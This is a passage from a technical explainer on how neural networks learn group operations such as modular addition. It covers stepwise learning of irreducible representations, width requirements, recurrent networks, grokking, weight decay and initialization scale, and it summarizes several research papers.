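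If x̂[ρ] stretches one direction more than the others, the neurons with the highest utility all favour that direction, but an exact fit needs neurons that cover every direction. Either these neurons would have to turn during the drop, or dormant neurons would have to fit the remaining directions later, which could split the drop into smaller ones. As in modular addition, the theorem on the drop does not prove that training reaches the lowest possible loss.

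The theory also assumes, as it does for modular addition, that a whole group of neurons activates together and that these neurons stay on their irrep during the drop. The measurements described earlier support the second assumption as an approximation when the starting weights are small.

Marchetti and colleagues also show the power of each irrep rising in steps, in the predicted order, for products of two elements in commutative and non-commutative groups. They chose encodings that would make the steps clear, spacing the power of the irreps well apart and usually making the coefficients of larger irreps multiples of the identity matrix. They found that clean staircases were more reliable when small irreps had much more power than large ones. The runs therefore show that the staircase exists outside modular addition, but give little evidence of how common it is for an arbitrary encoding.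 They also do not isolate the effect of dimension, since an encoding that gives small irreps more power would favour them anyway.

Another experiment varied the activation. The product of k inner products comes from the z^k term of σ, so a smooth activation should behave like the polynomial if its Taylor series at zero contains that term. GELU has a z² term but no z³ term, and tanh has a z³ term but no z² term. On cyclic groups, GELU networks learned irreps in much the same order as polynomial networks for sequences of two elements, and tanh networks did so for sequences of three. When the required term was missing, the networks seemed to learn several irreps more or less at once. ReLU has no Taylor series at zero because of its kink, but its learning curves also resembled those of the polynomial networks.

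### How many neurons the task needs

A neuron adds its inputs before applying σ, so it takes several neurons to compute a clean product. For two elements,

4z₁z₂ = (z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²,

which uses two squares. For three elements,

24z₁z₂z₃ = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)³ − (z₁ + z₂ − z₃)³ − (z₁ − z₂ + z₃)³ + (z₁ − z₂ − z₃)³,

which uses four cubes. In general, 2^(k−1) neurons with activation z^k can produce one product, and a known theorem in algebra shows that fewer cannot.

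One product is not enough to fit an irrep. In modular addition, multiplying k cosines gives a cosine of the sum of all k angles, but also cosines in which some angles have the opposite sign. Using k + 1 products with suitable phases cancels the unwanted ones. For a cyclic group this gives a sufficient width of

(k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊|G|/2⌋,

where the last factor is the number of non-zero frequencies. For two elements the formula gives the six neurons per frequency found earlier.

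| Elements in the sequence, k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per frequency | 6 | 16 | 40 | 96 | 224 |
| Width for 7 group elements | 18 | 48 | 120 | 288 | 672 |
| Width for 22 group elements | 66 | 176 | 440 | 1,056 | 2,464 |

Larger irreps need more products because the network has to multiply matrices. For two elements, each of the n² entries of ρ(g₁)ρ(g₂) is a sum of n products, so there are n³ products in total. For k elements, there are n^(k+1). The general formula of Marchetti and colleagues for a sufficient number of neurons multiplies this count by (k + 1)2^k and sums over the non-trivial irreps. Half as many neurons are enough if σ(z) = z^k.

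This count is higher than necessary in some cases. An irrep with real matrices produces no unwanted conjugate terms, so it does not need the factor k + 1. For two elements, the sign irrep of D₃ needs only two neurons, since (s₁ + s₂)² − (s₁ − s₂)² = 4s₁s₂ and the sign of a product is the product of the signs.

The width experiment described earlier for sums of two numbers is part of a set of 2,205 training runs in which Marchetti and colleagues used sequences of two to six elements. The width at which networks began to learn the task almost perfectly grew roughly as the formula predicts. The widest networks had 378 neurons. According to the formula, that is enough for every group in the experiment when the sequence has three elements, but only for groups of up to seven elements when the sequence has five, and for groups of up to three elements when the sequence has six.

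The formula gives a sufficient width, so a narrower network may also succeed, but the exponential factor is unavoidable for a network that forms exact products with the activation z^k. The runs used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's step, and drew 1,000 fresh sequences at every step instead of using the full table. They therefore test what networks of a given width can learn in practice, not whether they learn it in stages.

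### Recurrent networks

A network that combines the elements one after another avoids the exponential width. Marchetti and colleagues consider a recurrent network, which keeps a hidden vector h and updates it whenever it receives a new element g:

h ← σ(W_mix h + W_drive x_g), with σ(z) = z².

The recurrent network can reuse a two-layer network that multiplies two elements. It computes g₁g₂, feeds the encoded result back in as the first input with g₃ as the second, and continues to the end of the sequence. Its width does not depend on the length of the sequence. For sequences of six elements from a cyclic group of order 22, 66 neurons are enough, while the two-layer formula gives 2,464. A deeper network without recurrence can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel, which takes about log₂ k layers for a sequence of length k.

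In this construction, each neuron corresponds to a single irrep, and W_mix connects only neurons with the same irrep. W_mix is therefore block-diagonal when the neurons are sorted by irrep.

Marchetti and colleagues found a similar structure in recurrent networks trained on the group C_n × C_n, whose elements are pairs of numbers, with each coordinate added separately modulo n. The networks acquired irreps one at a time, the output weights specialized in single irreps, and W_mix became approximately block diagonal.

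This is the best evidence so far that one-at-a-time learning of irreps extends beyond two layers, but it is limited. The group is commutative, so all its irreps are one-dimensional and the network never has to multiply matrices. There is also no theory of the order in which the network learns the irreps, or of when it learns each one. Alternating gradient flows treat the output as a sum of separate neurons, whereas in a recurrent network each neuron's output passes through the others at the next step. The paper states that much more evidence is needed to establish that training reliably finds such solutions.

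### One irrep per neuron, without a claim about steps

He and colleagues study the same task for two elements, with one-hot inputs, the square activation and cross-entropy loss. They prove that almost every random start leads each neuron to a single irrep, together with its conjugate, and that the coefficient matrices of all three weight vectors within that irrep become rank one.

These matrices also fit together. In terms of arrows, the three weight vectors become proportional to

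a·ρ(g₁)c for the first input, c·ρ(g₂)b for the second, and a·ρ(g)b for the output.

The arrow c appears in both input terms. Summing the product of these terms over a full set of perpendicular arrows c, each of length 1, gives the output term at the correct answer, a·ρ(g₁g₂)b. Each neuron thus supplies one piece of a matrix multiplication. For modular addition, this relation reduces to the rule that the input phases add up to the output phase.

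In the proof, each neuron follows gradient ascent on an energy that matches the utility of the product term for one-hot inputs. He and colleagues classify all the points where the gradient of this energy vanishes. If a point with positive energy mixes several irreps or has a coefficient matrix of higher rank, the energy still increases in some direction, and random starts avoid such points with probability 1. A neuron can end up with any irrep, which is consistent with the earlier finding that weaker frequencies are also local maxima. The result does not require distinct scores.

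They checked the result on a group of 21 elements whose irreps have dimensions 1 and 3. Each of the 20 neurons they show had nearly all its weight on one irrep and its conjugate. During training, the second singular value of the coefficient matrices shrank towards zero relative to the first.

The theorem does not address steps, and they would not be visible in its set-up. In the first stage of training, all weight vectors have fixed length and only their directions change. The network's output stays small, so no neuron becomes active and changes the residual for the others. In the second stage, the directions are fixed and only the scales of the neurons grow. In the experiment, the loss stayed almost constant during the first stage and dropped during the second, after each neuron's irrep was determined. The proof also replaces the loss with an approximation for small outputs. Training on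 this approximation stays close to the real training path up to any fixed time if the scale is small enough.

An experiment by He and colleagues seems to contradict the bias towards small irreps. When they trained a wide network on S₄, the group of 24 rearrangements of four objects, more neurons ended up on larger irreps than on smaller ones. This happened even though the highest energy a neuron can reach is proportional to 1/√(Cn), as is the score for two elements.

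They attribute this to the random initialization. An irrep of dimension n occupies n² of the |G| dimensions of a weight vector, so higher-dimensional irreps tend to start with more of the vector's squared length. In D₃, for example, the two-dimensional irrep starts with four times as much as the sign irrep on average.

The two results are compatible because one is about how many neurons learn an irrep and the other about which irrep reaches the output first. With the learning rates that Marchetti and colleagues use, a neuron's speed depends on its direction, not its size. Even if only a few neurons learn the sign irrep, they grow faster and activate earlier than the many neurons that learn the two-dimensional one.

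With a single learning rate for all neurons, the starting size matters again. For one-hot inputs and irreps with real matrices, the wait is proportional to (√n/r)^(k−1), where r is the starting size of the aligned part. In D₃, the sign irrep therefore comes first only if its largest aligned part in any neuron starts more than 0.71 times as large as that of the two-dimensional irrep. A longer sequence widens the lead of whichever irrep the starting weights put ahead, so it does not always help the smaller irrep.

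The two measures can differ widely, as they do in the main S₅ network of Chughtai and colleagues. Only 7 of its 128 neurons used the sign irrep, which the network learned first, and 119 used the four-dimensional irrep that it learned much later.

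## When separate steps appear in training and when they do not

The theory describes the training loss of a network that starts from tiny weights and is trained on the whole addition table. Most experiments on modular addition withhold part of the table, apply weight decay, start from larger weights or use deeper networks, and each of these changes affects whether separate steps appear.

### Grokking is a different kind of delay

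On a small-weight plateau, the training loss is still high because the weights are too small to affect the output. In grokking, the training loss is already near zero, but the test accuracy, measured on withheld pairs, takes longer to rise. For example, Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. It soon fitted all of them, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs).

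The Fourier frequencies grew between the drop in training loss and the later drop in test loss. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five key frequencies kept in the output. This loss began to fall after about epoch 1,400, while the ordinary test loss dropped only after about epoch 9,400. They also found that with enough training pairs, the training and test losses fall sharply together some way into training.

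The small-weight theory does not explain grokking by itself. Gradient flow on the squared loss stops once the network fits the training pairs, so a network that had memorized them would not change further. The theory also relies on sums over the full table to cancel the squared terms and all products of different frequencies in a dormant neuron's utility, and these terms do not cancel completely when pairs are missing.

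For one-hot inputs and random Gaussian weights, the leftover is typically √(3(1 − ρ)/ρ) times the utility on the full table, where ρ is the fraction of pairs used in training. This ratio is 2.6 with 30% of the pairs and 1 with 75%. But for a neuron already aligned with one frequency, the leftover is only about 3% of the utility when p = 113 and training uses 30% of the pairs. Missing pairs therefore disturb a neuron far more before it aligns with a frequency than after.

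*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* is consistent with this. Its result on how many pairs are needed to keep a frequency a local maximum implies that the necessary fraction of the table shrinks like (log p)/p, which is about 3.6 times smaller for p = 127 than for p = 23. Missing data can also create local maxima at which neurons memorize individual pairs. Near the boundary, both kinds of maxima exist, and the learning rate can determine which kind training reaches. With 20% of the pairs modulo 127, training with Adam produced Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorizing features at 0.005.

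### How a network memorizes part of the table

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes three stages of grokking in a network trained with strong weight decay on 75% of the sums modulo 23. The network applies the same weights to both numbers, so it cannot distinguish 3 + 7 from 7 + 3. When it memorizes a pair, it also gets the reversed pair right. About 72% of the withheld pairs should have their reverse in the training set, so only the remaining 28% test whether the network has learned addition.

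In the first stage, the network memorizes the training pairs that occur in both orders before those that occur in only one. Its accuracy on the single-order pairs falls to zero for a while, and test accuracy falls from about 5% to zero, which is worse than guessing. This may be because every answer occurs exactly once in each row and column of the addition table, so a training pair that shares a number with a withheld pair always has a different answer. As long as the network generalizes mainly from shared numbers, training lowers the score of the withheld pair's correct answer.

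The same structure explains an odd finding about label noise. When Wang and colleagues replaced some of the training answers with random ones, the loss fell faster on the wrong answers than on the correct ones during the first 100 epochs. They attribute this to pairs that share both a number and an answer, which reinforce each other early in training. Two correctly labelled pairs can never share both. If 10% of the answers are random, a wrongly labelled pair has about 2 such partners on average and a correctly labelled pair about 0.2. An early drop in the training loss can therefore come from chance repetitions in the data, even if the network has not learned its first frequency.

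While the network memorizes, the frequencies in each neuron all grow, but at different speeds, much as they do near zero. In the second stage, the leading frequency keeps growing while weight decay shrinks the others, and the test loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%. The paper tracks these changes by averaging the neurons' sparsity and phase alignment over the whole network, which shows that neurons specialize but not the order in which frequencies enter the output.

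In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers on half of the pairs modulo 97 and found the directions in which the attention weights moved most over 20 consecutive steps. For addition, the effect of nudging the weights along these directions varied over the inputs mainly at one frequency. The leading directions separated from the rest in all 12 runs that grokked, and in none of the 12 runs on the same tasks without weight decay. This is consistent with the network learning one frequency at a time, but Xu doesn't track whether different frequencies are learned in turn.

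### Weight decay as a threshold

Wang and colleagues trained 2,000 GELU neurons on 80% of the pairs modulo 113, with a tenth of the training answers random. The strength of the weight decay determined what the network learned:

| Weight decay | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled training pairs | Learned | Learned | Learned | Not learned |
| Wrongly labelled training pairs | Memorized | Memorized | Ignored | Not learned |
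| Withheld pairs | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |

Their explanation is that weight decay sets a threshold which a frequency must cross in order to grow. The simple growth equation for one frequency shows how this works. With decay of strength λ it becomes

dr/dt = g r² − λ r,

where r is the size of the weights at that frequency and g is its growth rate. The size increases only if r(0) is greater than λ/g. Let T = 1/(g r(0)) be the take-off time without decay. The condition is then T < 1/λ, which has the same form as the threshold Wang and colleagues derive. If it holds, the frequency takes off at time −ln(1 − λT)/λ.

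| Decay λ | Take-off of a frequency with T = 50 | Take-off of a frequency with T = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.010 | 69 | 92 |
| 0.015 | 92 | 154 |
| 0.018 | 128 | Never |

Moderate decay widens the gap in time between two frequencies, and stronger decay removes the slower one. Decay could therefore make separate steps easier to see, but it could also leave the network with fewer frequencies.

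In a linear network the corresponding equation is dr/dt = (s − λ)r, so a mode grows if its strength s exceeds the weight decay λ, whatever its starting size. In modular addition the starting size matters too, and with λ fixed, no frequency grows if the starting weights are small enough. A theory that includes weight decay and takes the starting weights to zero would therefore have to shrink λ in proportion to the starting scale.

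Wang and colleagues used Adam instead of plain gradient descent, so this equation explains their results only qualitatively. They compared the true gradient with the simplified one, which contains only the Fourier terms of the full, noise-free table, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9. But their bound on the error from missing pairs and wrong labels has a part proportional to the weights, which comes from the linear part of GELU. The Fourier terms are proportional to the square of the weights, so at very small weights the bound no longer guarantees that they dominate. The square activation avoids this problem because it has no linear part.

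*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* gives weight decay another role. In the first stage of training it describes, the output weights fit the training answers using random hidden features, and the error that reaches the hidden layer shrinks. Weight decay stops the output weights from fitting the answers exactly, which leaves an error proportional to the decay strength. The hidden neurons learn frequencies from this remaining error. In an experiment with 40% of the pairs modulo 71, a network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

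The proposed effects of weight decay, which are preserving an error signal, filtering frequencies near zero and pruning the losing frequencies after memorization, could all be real, since they matter at different times. The three papers do not test them against one another. *Provable Scaling Laws* confirms Gromov's earlier report that networks can grok without weight decay or other regularization if the initial learning rate is large.

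### Larger starting weights

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, increasing the scale of the random initial weights gradually shortened the plateaus. At intermediate scales, the networks passed farther from the saddles and the plateaus were less pronounced, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

The growth law for modular addition shows why the plateaus fade. A neuron's output contains three factors of its weights, so at size 0.1 it is a thousandth of its value at size 1. We can count the time up to size 0.1 as the flat part of the wait and the time from 0.1 to 1 as the rise. In units of 1/g, they last as follows:

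| Starting size | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat part | 990 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Rise | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Starting at 0.01 still gives a clear plateau. At 0.05, the plateau is hardly longer than the rise, and at 0.1 it disappears. Frequencies with very different growth rates will still rise at different times, but those of similar strength will overlap.

With much larger weights, a very wide network can fit the data while each weight barely moves. This is called lazy training, and it is the clearest case of modular addition without separate steps. The tangent kernel, which compares the gradients at different examples, stays nearly constant. For one-hot inputs and independent random weights, the kernel depends only on which numbers two examples have in common. On the full table, this makes the error shrink at the same rate at every frequency, so all the frequencies grow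 together from the first step and the loss falls smoothly.

Steps can also appear when the initial weights are not small. Zhang and colleagues argue that steps depend on training starting near an invariant manifold on which the network acts like a narrower one. They started a linear network with large, low-rank weights plus a small perturbation. The loss fell quickly with no initial plateau, then showed plateaus and drops. The equivalent in modular addition would be to start with a few large neurons and the rest near zero. The large neurons should fit what they can immediately, and the network should learn later frequencies only as the other neurons grow.

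The starting scale also affects grokking. In the small-weight theory, smaller starting weights lengthen the wait, but Wang and colleagues found that, with suitable weight decay, they could shorten training. *Provable Scaling Laws* reports faster feature learning when the output weights start at zero, for p = 41, 89 and 127, and attributes this to removing the noise that random output weights send back to the hidden layer. Only the output weights were zero in that experiment, so the network did not start near the saddle at the origin. Wang and colleagues used Adam, whose steps stay about the same size even when the gradient is tiny, so a small start delays training much less than it would under gradient flow.

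A small initialization can also prevent grokking by letting the network learn useful features early, so that training and test accuracy rise together. The same paper warns that grokking can also be absent because the network is stuck with random features or has settled on features that only memorize the training data. The presence or absence of grokking is therefore a poor guide to whether a network learns its frequencies in steps.

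### Can a smooth loss curve hide separate steps?

A smooth loss curve could be the sum of many small steps. With one-hot inputs and p = 113, there are 56 frequencies, and each accounts for less than 2% of the loss. If each drop is still under way when the next begins, the curve looks smooth even though the network learns the frequencies in order. Averaging the loss over several random starts can also hide steps, because they occur at different times in different runs.

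The idea is plausible, but the loss curve alone can't confirm it, because a network that learned all its frequencies together could produce the same curve. The difference appears in the output power at each frequency over time, which Kunin and colleagues plotted for p = 20. Suppose all frequencies are equally strong and the unwanted terms cancel. If a frequency has reached a fraction h of its correct height, it has removed 1 − (1 − h)² of its share of the loss. At equal loss, the two kinds of learning then look quite different:

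| Loss remaining | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time: share of frequencies at full height | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| One at a time: total output power | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| All together: height of every frequency | 13% | 29% | 50% |
| All together: total output power | 2% | 9% | 25% |

When the loss has fallen by half, total output power is more than five times as high if the network learns one frequency at a time as it is if the network learns them all together. Total output power would therefore be enough to distinguish these two extremes, but not to identify the cases in between, where one frequency starts to rise before the previous one has finished. To identify those, researchers would need to record a curve for each frequency in a single run and compare how long each takes to rise with the time between one rise and the next.

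The measurement should include only the part of the output that depends on a + b in the correct way, because a neuron's unwanted terms also add power at its own frequency. The loss that Nanda and colleagues computed from the five key frequencies selects this part, and it would be a suitable test if computed for one frequency at a time.

Repeating the training from smaller initial weights would be less conclusive. If separate steps then appeared, this would show that the network can learn in steps, but the original run might still have learned all its frequencies together.

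### Deeper networks

More layers make the saddle at the origin flatter and the later saddles harder to analyse. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* studies later saddles where some hidden neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights, like the dormant neurons of AGF. For networks of any depth, with activations such as ReLU and powers of the input, it proves that training that starts close enough to such a saddle stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights remain small and converge in direction.

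In a deep network, a dormant neuron's signal passes through neurons that are already active, which makes the proof harder. The output scales as a simple power of all the weights together, but not of the small weights alone. The proof shows that near the saddle the output splits into a part that does not depend on the small weights and a part that scales as a power of them. In the limiting direction, the squared norm of a neuron's incoming weights is a fixed multiple of the squared norm of its outgoing weights. For the square activation the multiple is two, which agrees with the conserved quantity for two-layer networks.

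This theorem extends the plateau half of AGF to deep networks. It does not show that training reaches such a saddle, or where training goes afterwards. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent next approaches another saddle of the same kind, with some neurons still at zero. The theory also assumes a network with one output, so it does not directly cover modular addition, which needs p outputs.

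Bantzis and colleagues study how the weights of deep ReLU networks leave the origin. An escape direction is one along which the weights can grow without changing direction, and the optimal escape direction is the one along which they grow fastest. In the optimal direction, the weight matrices of later layers are close to rank one. The ratio of the second singular value to the first in layer ℓ is at most of order ℓ^(−1/4), a bound that decreases slowly with depth. The bound contains a constant that depends on the data, and if that constant is 1, the theorem gives no information about layers before the 81st.

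Experiments by Bantzis and colleagues show the effect much earlier. In a six-layer network trained on handwritten digits, one singular value dominated every layer after the first drop, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second emerged towards the end of training. The plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four. They suggest that ReLU networks may need depth as well as small weights to show clear steps, whereas linear networks need only small weights.

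Early layers do not always have rank one either. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with eight points on a circle and targets that alternate between 1 and −1. In a three-layer network, the best escape direction with rank-one layers has speed 0.414, while one with a rank-two first layer has speed 0.5. Wider networks found the faster kind more often. A conjecture about later saddles is that the width of the narrowest layer that the network effectively uses grows from one saddle to the next.

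Bantzis and colleagues do not study modular addition either, and their result would not fit it well. If the last weight matrix has rank one, every output is a multiple of a single fixed vector. The correct answers at one frequency lie on a circle, which takes two perpendicular vectors to describe. If a deep ReLU network kept a rank-one last layer until the next saddle, the first drop could therefore remove at most half of the loss from its strongest frequency. The network would then learn only part of a frequency at each step, unless the second direction grew in the last layer before the first drop ended.
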